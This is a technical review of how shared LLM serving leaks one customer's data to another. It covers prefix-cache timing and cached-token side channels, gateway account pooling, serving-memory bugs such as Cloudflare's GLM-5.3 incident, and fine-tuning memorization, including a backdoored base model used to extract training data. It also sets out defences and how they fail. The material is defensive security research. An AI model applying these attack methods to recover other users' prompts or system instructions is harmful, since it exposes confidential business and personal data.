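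To measure how widely a provider shared its cache, the researchers tested for caching with a single user, then between two users in one organization, and finally between users in different organizations. They moved to the next level only after detecting caching at the previous one. Each test used at most about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, and at seven of these, customers with no connection to each other shared a cache.

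| Provider, autumn 2024 | Model tested | Who shared the cache | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.80 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.84 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.77 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.71 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.90 |
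| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organization | 0.79 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organization | 0.84 |

The last column measures how well response times separate the two sets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fastest replies were almost always hits, but many hits were no faster than an ordinary miss. Replicate's perfect score came from processing times that it measured on its own servers, so they don't include network delays. More than half of the 17 providers returned such times with their replies, often in undocumented fields.

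OpenAI's embedding model shared its prompt cache across organizations, although its chat model did not. This matters for a service like the contractor's assistant, which embeds every question. The embedding model's leak was harder to exploit, since the researchers had to send the first prompt up to 25 times to detect it, probably because OpenAI and Microsoft spread requests over several servers with separate caches. The test also showed that the embedding model reads text strictly from beginning to end, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Only a model of that type can reuse a matching opening.

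The audit by Gu and colleagues can miss caching. It found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though DeepSeek's replies reported cached tokens. Song and colleagues did find a difference, possibly because their documents were more than twice as long as the audit's 5,000-token prompts. The audit also tested only one or two models at each provider, so the seven providers it identified may not be the only ones.

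Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The table is therefore a historical record and unsuitable for choosing a provider today.

### Customers pooled behind one account

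Many developers use a gateway, also called a relay, which gives them one interface to models from many companies. The gateway logs in to each provider with its own credentials, so the provider treats the gateway as a single customer.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) adapted Gu and colleagues' audit to OpenRouter, a large gateway, in November and December 2025. Accounts that called OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly did not share caches, which suggests that Fireworks, one of the seven in the 2024 audit, had fixed the problem. When the same requests went through two OpenRouter accounts, the accounts shared caches at all three providers. Groq reported a cache hit for every request from the second account, and OpenAI for only 4.8%. The sharing disappeared when each OpenRouter user supplied their own provider credentials.

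Sun and colleagues investigated where gateways stop distinguishing between their customers. They ran five open-source gateways with two customers each and connected them to OpenAI and Anthropic. Customer A sent a long random text, customer B sent the same text, A repeated it, and B sent an unrelated one. On OpenAI, every gateway produced the same counts of cached tokens for the four requests: 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. The second count shows that B's request hit the cache entry that A's request had created. The third confirms that the cache was working, and the fourth that the service didn't report a hit for every request. The results with Anthropic followed the same pattern.

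An operator could configure any of the five gateways to give each customer a separate provider account, but none did so by default. Three chose an account separately for each request, so over time each customer's prompts ended up in every account's cache. Buying more accounts without changing this setting would spread the prompts further instead of separating the customers.

Sun and colleagues examined 28 popular models on OpenRouter, which reports 10 million users, during the summer of 2026. They found cached text crossing between customers on 12 of the models, which together handled about a third of the traffic to the 28. Only one test was clearly negative, 11 were inconclusive, and they didn't test the other four models. Fahey had reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the test code, but didn't reply after Fahey granted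 it.

On one live gateway, Sun and colleagues also recovered a text instead of just confirming one. They put an eight-word secret in a prompt sent from a second account of their own. Each word was one of four known to the attacker, so there were 4^8 = 65,536 possible secrets. They identified all eight words correctly, but they used the reported counts of cached tokens, not response times, and chose conditions that favoured the attacker.

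### Who shares a cache today

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues collected the providers' current rules for prefix caches, including how many separate caches a customer can have.

| Service | Who can share a cache | Limit on separate caches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organization | OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request |
| Anthropic, directly | One workspace | 100 workspaces per organization |
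| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | One organization | One cache per organization |
| Google Gemini | One project | Not examined |

According to OpenAI's current guide, caching is on by default for the models that support it, so a software firm can end up with a cache shared by all its tenants without having chosen to. Anthropic caches a prompt only if the firm enables caching in the request, which gives the firm a chance to consider who will share the cache.

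The limits matter for a firm with many tenants. A firm with 300 tenants on Anthropic's service, for example, cannot fully separate them in 100 workspaces. If it spreads them evenly, three tenants share each cache, and 300 of the 44,850 possible pairs of tenants could observe each other. In a single workspace, all of the pairs could.

Measurements mostly agree with the documentation. Sun and colleagues found no cache sharing between customers on Gemini, and Gu and colleagues' audit matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had documented for their chat models in 2024. One possible exception came in 2026, at a provider that Sun and colleagues don't name, where two teams read the same cached text when both used the same conversation identifier. Sun and colleagues didn't vary the identifier, so they can't say whether it caused the sharing.

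### Obstacles for an attacker

Response times measured over the internet are an unreliable way to detect prefix cache hits. In Fahey's direct tests of Groq from a single account, cached replies took longer on average than uncached ones (0.77 seconds compared with 0.46), although Groq's own counts confirmed that the cache was working. Sun and colleagues rechecked 380 replies that they had already labelled as hits or misses, and response times identified only 56% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They hadn't designed that set to measure time to first token, so it is weak evidence against better-planned timing tests. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) concludes that signal strength depends on match length, model size, load and hardware. Gu and colleagues found no clear effect of model size on one live service, but their detection fell towards chance as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

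A developer who buys access to a model may not need to measure response times, because providers report how many cached tokens they reused. These counts are a side channel without network noise, so pooled gateway accounts are a greater risk than the timing results alone suggest. Employees of the contractor's rivals normally see only the assistant's answer and how long it took, unless the software firm passes the counts on to them.

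An attacker also has to act before the cached text is deleted. When OpenAI announced prompt caching in 2024, it said it usually cleared caches after 5 to 10 minutes without use and always within an hour. DeepSeek kept them for hours to days at the time, according to Zheng and colleagues. More traffic shortens the window. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the attack recovered much less text once there were more than about 200 users, who together sent less than one request per second. Their server kept cached states only in the processor's memory, and services that move them to disk can keep them far longer. Semantic caches can keep entries for days or longer.

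Large services may also run many servers, each with its own cache. If an attacker's request goes to a different server from the victim's, the reply is slow even if the victim's server has cached the text. Wu and colleagues didn't test their attack on a public cloud, and they named the use of many servers as the main difference from their experiment.

Recovering unknown text is much harder than confirming a suspicion. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts from live services and couldn't reliably detect a match on one additional token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first request puts the same text in the cache. Errors also compound, as they do in the database attacks, because each guess depends on the tokens before it. If errors are independent, an attacker recovers 20 tokens in a row 82% of the time at 99% accuracy per token, but only 8% of the time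 at 88%, the accuracy of Song and colleagues' single measurements.

The number of requests also grows quickly with the number of options per word. Sun and colleagues used 258 requests to recover their eight words, each with four options, including the requests that ruled out other explanations. With 2,048 options per word, the same method would have taken 98,370. They tried eight options per word on a live service, but both attempts ended early because one reply unexpectedly missed the cache. An attacker who tolerated more errors could use fewer requests, but Sun and colleagues found no live service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

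Several of these obstacles disappear if the attacker already has the text and only wants to know whether somebody else has used it. A cache hit on a long document changes the response time much more than a hit on one token, so a single request can be enough. The DeepSeek test used this kind of attack, which is the most realistic threat to a service whose tenants share one provider account.

The attacker must still work out who sent the text. Zheng and colleagues couldn't link the inputs they recovered to particular people, and they consider this a serious limit on the practical use of their attack. Identifying the sender is easier if the prompt contains a name or an account number, or if only a few customers share the cache. The content can also identify the sender. For example, the crane supplier might use the same assistant as the building contractor and have its own copy of their hire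 contract. If the assistant puts uploaded documents right after its standing instructions, the supplier could submit the contract and see whether the reply came unusually fast. Only one other company is likely to have submitted that text, so a fast reply would suggest that the contractor had just been studying it.

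## Limiting cache sharing and what it costs

In the hire contract example, the crane supplier could learn what the contractor had been studying because both companies' prompts went through one cache and a hit sped up the reply. A service can stop customers from reusing each other's cached text, or let them share it and try to hide the time saved.

### The cost of a narrower scope

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user, workspace or organization. Outsiders can't get a hit on the group's text, so they have nothing to measure. Members of the group can still observe one another. A cache for each tenant protects the contractor from the crane supplier, but not a manager from a colleague who suspects what the manager has been asking. The easiest mistake is to rely on the model provider's separation between organizations, which treats a software firm and all its tenants as one organization.

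Narrower cache scopes make the model repeat more work. Suppose 1,000 customers each send 100 requests, all beginning with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. Without a cache, the model processes those instructions 100,000 times, or 200 million tokens. With a separate cache for each customer, it processes them 1,000 times, or 2 million tokens. With one shared cache, it processes them once, or 2,000 tokens.

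| Requests per customer | Tokens without a cache | Tokens with a cache per customer | Tokens with one shared cache | Work saved by a cache per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 2 million | 2,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 million | 2 million | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 million | 2 million | 2,000 | 90% |
| 100 | 200 million | 2 million | 2,000 | 99% |

If each customer sends the same request n times, separate caches save 1 − 1/n of the work. Separating caches therefore adds little computation compared with sharing one, unless customers rarely repeat their own requests.

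The model must also process the new text in each request, whether the cache is shared or separate. This makes the overall saving from a shared cache much smaller than the thousandfold difference in each row of the table. If each request adds 500 new tokens, 100 requests per customer add 50 million tokens across all customers. Separate caches raise the total to 52 million, only 4% more than with a shared cache. At two requests per customer, separate caches triple the total, from about 1 million to 3 million.

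These figures assume that the cache never discards anything. At Song and colleagues' estimate of 524,000 bytes per token, one copy of the opening takes about 1 GB on a model with 7 billion parameters. *CacheSolidarity* reports that such a model leaves about 27 GB free on a 40 GB A100. That is enough for 26 copies, not 1,000, so the provider must use more processors, move copies to slower storage, or compute them again. A customer who sends one request an hour also gains nothing from a private cache that lasts five minutes, whereas other customers' requests would keep a shared copy in the cache.

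Cache reuse varies widely between workloads. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured it in three collections of prompts. In one set of chatbot conversations, the reuse rate was 7% within users and 25% between them. The corresponding rates were 31% and 9% in a set of longer conversations, and zero and 63% in a set of varied tasks. Giving each user a separate cache increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% on a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion.

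A company with 200 employees using one assistant sends far more repeated queries than one person does. The loss measured with a separate cache for each user is therefore probably larger than the loss with one cache per tenant, which is what the contractor's software firm needs.

### A secret value in the cache key

The program that runs the model has to enforce the scope. vLLM identifies each block of a prompt by a hash of its tokens and of the block before it. According to vLLM's *Prefix caching*, a request can include a cache salt, a value that vLLM mixes into the first block's hash. The salt changes every later hash too, so only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's blocks. The project added this option after the timing leak was disclosed as CVE-2025-46570. W&B's *Prefix caching* describes the same control for customers of a hosted service.

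The salt is optional, and a firm that never sets it leaves all its tenants in one cache. Letting users choose the salt is no safer, because a rival could enter the contractor's salt. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) proposes that the server compute the salt from a secret key and the customer's verified identity. In Addagada's simulations, this step alone accounted for all of the reduction in attack success.

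SGLang keeps prompts in a tree where texts with the same opening share a branch. Chu and colleagues used it unmodified as their example of a cache without isolation. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested SGLang with either a separate tree for each tenant or extra values in the cache keys. Three published attacks recovered up to 92% of their targets on the undefended server, but at most 1% with either defense.

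Only software that can identify the tenants can choose the right salt. A model provider sees only accounts, and a gateway may have merged many customers into one account. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, therefore recommend that model services accept an isolation key from whichever layer can distinguish the tenants.

### Unique text early in the prompt

A firm that can't set a salt can separate its customers by putting an identifier in each prompt. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends putting the standing instructions first, then a unique identifier for the user or session, then retrieved documents, and the user's question last. Each user or session then has separate cache entries for everything after the identifier, while the instructions before it stay shared. In the 1,000-customer example, the model would still process the 2,000-token opening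 only once.

NVIDIA advises making the identifier anonymous and hard to guess, and changing it periodically. Each change discards the customer's cached text after the identifier. The identifier must also come before the uploaded contract to protect it. Placing it before the instructions separates everything, but customers can then no longer share the cached instructions.

Addagada proposes a similar arrangement inside the serving program, which would add the salt only where private text begins. For a prompt of 2,119 tokens with a shared opening of 2,000, the estimated time to first token is 41 milliseconds, compared with 150 without a cache and 33 with the whole prompt cached. The arrangement would therefore keep about 93% of the time saved by caching the whole prompt, or an estimated 63% with a shared opening of 1,500 tokens. vLLM's salt doesn't support this, because it always applies from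 the first block.

If the instructions aren't secret, salting the prompt's opening as well adds no protection because, as Addagada argues, the opening is the same for everyone. But Song and colleagues recovered parts of a chatbot's hidden instructions through a shared prefix cache, so a firm that treats its instructions as confidential should salt them too.

NVIDIA also suggests giving each tenant its own cache or cache keys, turning off prefix caching for high-risk uses, and watching for many nearly identical requests. Monitoring can catch someone guessing an unknown text, but someone who already has the text may need only one request to check whether it is cached.

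### Larger cache blocks

A cache reuses only whole blocks, so larger blocks force an attacker to guess more tokens at once. Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reproduces tests in which blocks of two tokens still gave a clear timing signal. Addagada calculates that vLLM's default block size of 16 tokens allows about 10⁸³ different blocks with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, far too many to try.

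Most of this protection disappears when the attacker knows the surrounding text. If a block contains a standard phrase and an eight-digit account number, the attacker has at most 10⁸ possibilities to try, and fewer if they know some of the digits. Checking one suspected number takes a single request, whatever the block size. Larger blocks make it harder to reconstruct free text but barely hinder an attacker checking a specific guess.

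Caching only whole blocks adds little computation. With blocks of 128 tokens, a 2,000-token opening fills 15 blocks and leaves 80 tokens, or 4%, to compute each time. A firm is more likely to go wrong by relying on blocks alone to protect forms and templates, where only a few fields are unknown.

### Delaying replies

A provider can also keep one shared cache and delay replies to cache hits so that they take as long as misses, as Gu and colleagues suggested. Sun and Xiao show that this doesn't hide the hit. A server handles waiting requests in order, so when it skips work on one request, all those behind it finish sooner. In their test, a match on 1,024 tokens made each of 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can detect the hit by timing their other requests in the same queue.

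The leak was measured as the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of giving that answer when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and always answering correctly scores 1. Even when the cache hit's own reply was perfectly disguised, the advantage was 0.96 to 0.99 on idle servers running vLLM and SGLang. On a vLLM server that was also handling recorded traffic at up to half its capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

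Sun and Xiao used their own servers and tested no commercial service. Their attack can confirm a known text but can't recover an unknown one. It also works poorly when a provider spreads requests over servers with separate caches. With requests distributed in turn among four servers, a single attempt on a 1,024-token text had an advantage of 0.02 to 0.11. But honest customers' requests then miss the cache as often as the attacker's.

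Random delays on every reply would have to be very long to hide cache hits. Noise of 20 milliseconds, which stopped an attack in Addagada's simulation, left the attacker's advantage at about 0.99 for matches of 1,024 tokens or more. Reducing it to 0.1 took an average delay 9 to 16 times as long as the time a hit saved the waiting requests. Hiding the 0.07 seconds saved by a 1,024-token match would slow every reply by more than half a second on average. With delays that long, customers would be better off without a shared cache.

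### Sharing only text judged harmless

Selective sharing is meant to keep most of the speed by separating only sensitive text. In SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, every new block starts as private, so only the user who created it can reuse it. Three background checks then determine whether others may use it. The first looks for fixed patterns such as email addresses, and the second uses a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. If the small model's result is uncertain, the service's own large model examines the text together with the earlier conversation. A slow check delays sharing but not the reply. A monitor makes a block private again if its pattern of use looks like probing.

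The scheme depends on recognizing sensitive text. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the pattern check was right 37% to 39% of the time. The small model was right about 97% of the time on ordinary prompts but only about 50% on longer ones with more context. On those longer prompts, DeepSeek-R1, used as the third check, was right more than 90% of the time. But fewer than 8% of requests reach the third check, and it can't correct mistakes the small model makes confidently.

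Detectors of personal data can also miss new kinds of sensitive text. Chu and colleagues tested a ready-made detector with a reported accuracy of 99.4%, and it found only 33% of the items from 16 types that were new to it.

CacheSolidarity rebuilt SafeKV, whose code isn't public, and tested it on four collections of real prompts. The rebuilt version missed the secrets in about 3% of prompts. The misses included an email address spelled out in words, a remark about collecting insulin every week, and a statement by someone who worked in a city's only bakery. None of these fits a standard pattern, though each could identify a person or reveal an illness.

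These tests covered personal information, and business secrets may be harder to recognize. The contractor's hire contract might contain no personal data, and a detector could reasonably treat its clauses as harmless. An operator can add project names and similar terms to SafeKV's pattern list, but must think of them in advance.

Even a perfect classifier can't prevent every leak, because harmless text, such as a public article about an illness, can still reveal what someone was looking for. Sun and Xiao simulated a user asking questions of a RAG system that held 48 Wikipedia articles. An attacker who knew when the user asked had to pick which of four candidates was the first passage retrieved. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by guessing.

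### Reacting to suspicious reuse

CacheSolidarity, also known as PrefixWall, records who created each block and flags the block when another user first reuses it, without examining the text. After that, users can reuse blocks beyond the flagged one only if they created them. Users therefore still share a common opening but not the different texts that follow it. The check adds 0.007 milliseconds per request.

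The first reuse still succeeds, so an attacker whose first guess is right gets a hit. In the four collections, this exposed an average of 3.2% of prompts with secrets. Secrets in a prompt's first block, which has no earlier block to flag, were also exposed. Sun and Xiao detected first hits with an advantage of 0.98. The flags also leaked information, because the point where reuse stops depends on what another user sent. Reading them gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

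CacheSolidarity can also turn its protection off when hits and misses take about equally long, as they do on a busy server. An administrator sets the threshold for this. Attacks stopped succeeding only at thresholds above about 60%, but *CacheSolidarity* recommends 20% to 40% for services that need speed, because it argues that heavy load already hides the timing difference. Sun and Xiao's measurements weaken that argument. On a server at a quarter or half of capacity, the delay of the hit itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text, but the delays of the requests behind it still gave 0.98 or more.

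Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, combines monitoring with delays. Someone reconstructing an unknown text has to try many continuations of the same opening, which an ordinary user rarely does. Mirage counts each user's new continuations after an opening that the operator has marked as sensitive. The first one passes at full speed. If a second follows quickly, Mirage delays replies until they are as slow as nearly all genuine misses. It delays every word of a reply equally, so the gaps between words look normal.

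With Mirage on Llama 3 8B, an ordinary first request received its first token after 150 milliseconds, compared with 149 without a defence. During an attack, the delay rose to 418 milliseconds. Padding every sensitive request would have imposed a similar delay on ordinary users. Yan and Zhang also adapted Mirage to a semantic cache, where it lowered an attacker's success rate in telling whether someone had asked about a topic from 99% to between 47% and 54%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

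Allowing the first request through without delay is a problem for the contractor, because the supplier has a copy of the contract and needs only one guess. An operator can remove the allowance, but that delays even the first ordinary request. Each signed-in user also has a separate count, so someone with several accounts gets several guesses without delay. Openings that an operator wrongly marks as public get no protection. Mirage also delays the reply but lets the server use the time saved for other requests. Sun and Xiao measured this kind of signal, but they didn't test Mirage.

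### Speed recovered and leakage left

| System | Speed compared with separate caches | Leakage measured by its designers |
|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput. In long conversations, 12% extra delay over full sharing instead of 50% on Qwen3-235B, and 34% instead of 118% on DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker could tell hits from misses in under 6% of test periods |
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 30% lower latency and 70% more cache reuse | About 4% of prompts with secrets unprotected |
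| Mirage | About 1.6 times the throughput at high load on Llama 3 8B. Separate caches delayed the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters | Three attacks recovered 0% to 0.4% of targets |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each group chose its own models, prompts and measure of leakage. Results for the same system also differ. In the CacheSolidarity tests, SafeKV was slow when its small language model shared a processor with the main model, and much faster when the small model had its own. Yan and Zhang found SafeKV as fast as an undefended server on harmless prompts. None of the leakage figures covers the speed-up of other requests in the queue.

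In Chu and colleagues' own tests, when all prompts began with the same instructions of about 8,000 tokens, sharing only those instructions was slightly faster than SafeKV. This simpler rule needs no classifier, and NVIDIA's prompt order achieves much the same. The rule helps less when customers' prompts also have long documents in common.

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit on what any shared cache can offer. If customers benefit from each other's text, the benefit reaches them as something they can observe, and an attacker can observe it too. Let ε be the largest advantage that the service allows an attacker, k the number of other customers who use a text, and R the range of the quantity that matters, such as a delay that can vary by up to one second. Then

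average gain from sharing the text ≤ R × k × ε

At ε = 0, customers gain nothing and only the provider can keep the savings. With ε = 0.01 and R = 1 second, sharing a text that one other customer uses can save at most 10 milliseconds on average. For a text that 1,000 others use, the formula gives 10 seconds, which exceeds the 1-second range and so sets no limit. This fits the case for sharing standing instructions, since a hit on text that everybody sends reveals almost nothing about any one customer.

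## Shared inference memory and jointly trained models

A cache salt controls whose stored text a request may reuse, but it doesn't help if a fault makes the model read memory that still holds another customer's data. This can happen without an attack. If a provider trains a model on both customers' data, the model can also store one customer's text in its weights and reproduce it for the other.

### Cloudflare's leak without an attacker

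Cloudflare's Workers AI service runs open models for customers. From 27 August to 9 September 2026, 155 responses from one of these models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, contained data from other customers' requests. All 155 were to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, or roughly half a million words. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the software that ran the model.

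*GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how the two faults combined. Cloudflare ran GLM-5.3 on two groups of machines. The "prefill" machines read the prompt and compute its KV states, and the "decode" machines receive those states over a fast network link and write the answer. Both store the states in fixed blocks of memory called pages. When a request ends, the server leaves that request's data in the pages until the next request overwrites it, which is common practice because it saves time.

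Cloudflare had set the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the prefill machines could hold the states of only 681,280 tokens, about 65% of that. Cloudflare knew about the gap before the launch and expected SGLang to reject prompts that didn't fit.

SGLang marked such prompts as rejected and replaced each one with a single-token placeholder. But Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) reports that a later step checked whether the request had finished but not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request went on to the decode machines. The prefill machines had written only one page, but the decode machines read all the pages reserved for the original long prompt. The other pages still held states from earlier requests, which the model treated as part of the prompt. The customer received a fluent answer that drew on other customers' text, with a success status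 code.

Cloudflare's pre-launch tests checked status codes and the speed and delivery of replies, but not whether the answers were correct. A test with an overlong prompt would therefore have passed unless it expected an error. One long prompt with a question about its contents would probably have exposed the fault.

Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, 52 days before GLM-5.3 went live on Workers AI. That report described garbled output, not a leak. On a single-user server, leftover memory contains only that user's text, so the bug looks like an output quality problem.

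Gadi Evron of the security firm Knostic reported the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme late on 8 September. The next day Cloudflare declared an incident and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched SGLang. Cloudflare enlarged the prefill memory to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the longest prompt, and now compares the two sizes before each deployment.

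Cloudflare found no evidence of deliberate exploitation, and the affected requests looked like ordinary use of long prompts. Exploiting the fault would have been cheap, since a prompt of 681,280 tokens costs about 95 cents at Cloudflare's listed price of $1.40 per million input tokens. But the sender couldn't have chosen whose text came back, because that depended on who had used the same machines shortly before.

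The public notice on 9 September classed the event as minor and mentioned only increased errors with GLM-5.3, according to the copy in IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026). Cloudflare's full account, published 47 days later, doesn't say whether the company told the customers whose text had leaked. Those customers couldn't have found out themselves, because their own requests had worked normally.

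### Late writes into another request's memory

On the day of Cloudflare's report, SGLang's developers published a post about a wider class of faults, which Cornelißen also summarizes. If a customer cancels a request while the prefill machine is still sending its states, the decode machine may treat the reserved memory as free and give it to another request. The rest of the first customer's data then arrives in that memory. The developers call this a "distributed use-after-free", after the programming error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed.

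SGLang's default configurations have had this problem since version 0.4, from early 2025. It affects only installations that put the two steps on separate servers and move the states with the transfer programs Mooncake, NIXL or MORI.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes GLM-5.3 and had a fault of this kind with an earlier model. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of its coding agents saw garbled text, repetition and odd characters. Engineers couldn't reproduce these errors until they imitated the live system under heavy load, where 3 to 5 requests in 10,000 went wrong. One cause was that the decode machines reused memory before the prefill machines had finished writing to it. Z.ai made the decode machines wait for confirmation that no writes were under way. This cut the rate of faults from over 0.001% of requests to below 0.0003%, which at 100 million requests a day could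 still mean up to 300 faults a day.

The summary does not mention any customer's text reaching anyone else. But the symptoms resemble the garbled output described in the July report on SGLang, so an operator with many customers should treat unexplained garbling as a possible leak until it has ruled one out.

SGLang's October releases protect against late writes by default, starting with version 0.5.21 for Mooncake and NIXL and 0.5.22 for MORI. Older release lines don't get the fixes. The developers also added a checksum, a short number computed from the transferred states, which the decode machine compares with one it computes itself before using the states. The checksum is off by default because it slows the server, and it doesn't yet work with every model design.

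LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) describes the 4 December release as the start of clearer compatibility rules. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026) says that this version rejects some settings that the 0.5 series only warned about, adjusted or ignored. This makes it harder to run a server on a wrong assumption, as Cloudflare did, but operators still have to compare the memory with the prompt limit themselves.

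Cloudflare had already built a different check, which it described in *Smaller, faster, safer* on 3 August. The server gives every memory page a tag that changes whenever the page passes to another request. Before the model reads a page, the server compares the tag with the one recorded for that request, and aborts the request if they differ. In tests with 1 to 8 simultaneous requests, the check reduced throughput by less than 1%. Cloudflare enables the check separately for each deployment, and the post predates GLM-5.3's launch.

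The tags probably would not have stopped the September leak. They show whether a page belongs to a request, and the decode machines were reading pages that did belong to the rejected request, but the contents of those pages were the problem. A checksum on the contents, or erasing pages before reuse, addresses that directly.

Erasing may take less time than the usual practice suggests. Song and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, the states of 10,000 tokens take up about 5.2 GB, which an A100 can move in about 3.5 milliseconds. Computing those states takes about 450 milliseconds. The estimate assumes that the processor writes as fast as it reads and that no other requests compete for the same memory. Erasing a page also can't stop a late write that arrives after the page has been reassigned.

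All these checks depend on outsiders not controlling the server. In November 2026 an intruder used a different SGLang flaw to run code on a server at NEAR AI (2026), and could have watched customers' requests as the server processed them.

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

ChatGPT leaked data in a similar way on 20 March 2023, but through the website's ordinary software rather than the model's memory. Four days later, OpenAI attributed the leak to a bug in an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, where it cached users' information.

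The library kept a pool of open connections, each of which handled requests and replies in order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request on that connection received it. Usually the reply was the wrong type and caused an error. If the type matched, the server accepted another user's data as valid. A change OpenAI had introduced that morning greatly increased cancelled requests, so a rare fault became common enough for users to notice.

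Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The same bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and payment addresses, the last four digits of card numbers and expiry dates. OpenAI thought very few people's details had reached someone else.

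In both incidents, a request stopped early, one part of the system didn't account for it, and another user received something that looked valid. OpenAI told affected users that their payment details might have been exposed, and its repair included a check that cached data belong to the user who requested them. That check works for account records, which identify their owner, but KV states don't, so Cloudflare's equivalent has to track pages instead.

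### Fine-tuning on several customers' data

Data left in memory lasts until another request overwrites it, but text that a model learns in training stays until someone replaces the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of text, such as a company's support tickets. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give that text a higher probability. The model can learn an unusual sentence word for word if training repeats it often enough.

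If the contractor's software firm fine-tunes one model on every tenant's tickets, the model may complete a rival employee's sentence about late crane deliveries with the contractor's own wording. A tenant filter can't prevent this because it checks retrieved passages, while the model generates text from weights that don't record which tenant's text shaped them.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a way to measure such memorization. Before training, researchers plant a random secret, for example a six-digit door code, in the training text. Afterwards they rank all possible codes by the probability that the model gives them. The result is called exposure:

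exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

With a million possible codes, a planted code ranked first has an exposure of about 20 bits, the maximum. One ranked 1,000th has about 10 bits, and one ranked in the middle has 1 bit, which is typical of a model that has learned nothing about the code. The measure detects partial memorization, which an attacker could use to shorten a list of guesses even if the model never writes the code unprompted.

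Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. They studied pretraining, not fine-tuning, but support tickets have the same problem with repetition because every message in a thread may quote the earlier ones. Removing duplicates before training is an easy precaution.

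Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, tracked which personal details a model could repeat during training. Some details that it couldn't repeat at first became extractable after it trained on similar-looking ones, and these accounted for up to a third of the memorized details in their tests. Adding personal details to the training data increased memorization of others by up to about 7.5 times, and removing some caused the model to memorize different ones. One tenant's data can therefore affect how much the model reveals about another's, and a firm that deletes a departing tenant's records and retrains has to repeat its tests on the new model.

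A malicious tenant can exploit this dependence. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who contributes part of a training set and wants to learn about the rest. By controlling less than 0.1% of the data, the attacker made inference about chosen records 10 to 100 times more effective. In a joint model for several hundred tenants, every tenant contributes data and can query the model, so an ordinary customer is in the same position as the attacker in that study.

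The highest extraction figures come from *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that the attacker released the base model and planted a hidden weakness in it. After another company fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples, the attacker could recover up to 76.3% of the training questions exactly, and up to 94.9% under more favourable conditions. These figures don't measure the risk between tenants, because a neighbouring tenant would not have planted anything in the base model. The attack does show that a fine-tuned model can hold much more of its training text than its normal answers reveal.

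Differential privacy can limit memorization by adding noise during training, but it usually protects one training record at a time. If the privacy loss limit for one record is ε, the limit for a group of m records is m × ε. A tenant with 5,000 tickets about the same dispute therefore gets almost no protection from a limit of ε = 1 per ticket. To protect the tenant, the firm would have to treat all of the tenant's records as one unit, which takes much more noise.

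### A small adapter for each customer

The alternative to joint fine-tuning is to train on each tenant's data separately. A complete model for every tenant would be expensive, so firms often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared base model behaves. In the most common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the base weights W stay fixed and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A:

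W′ = W + BA

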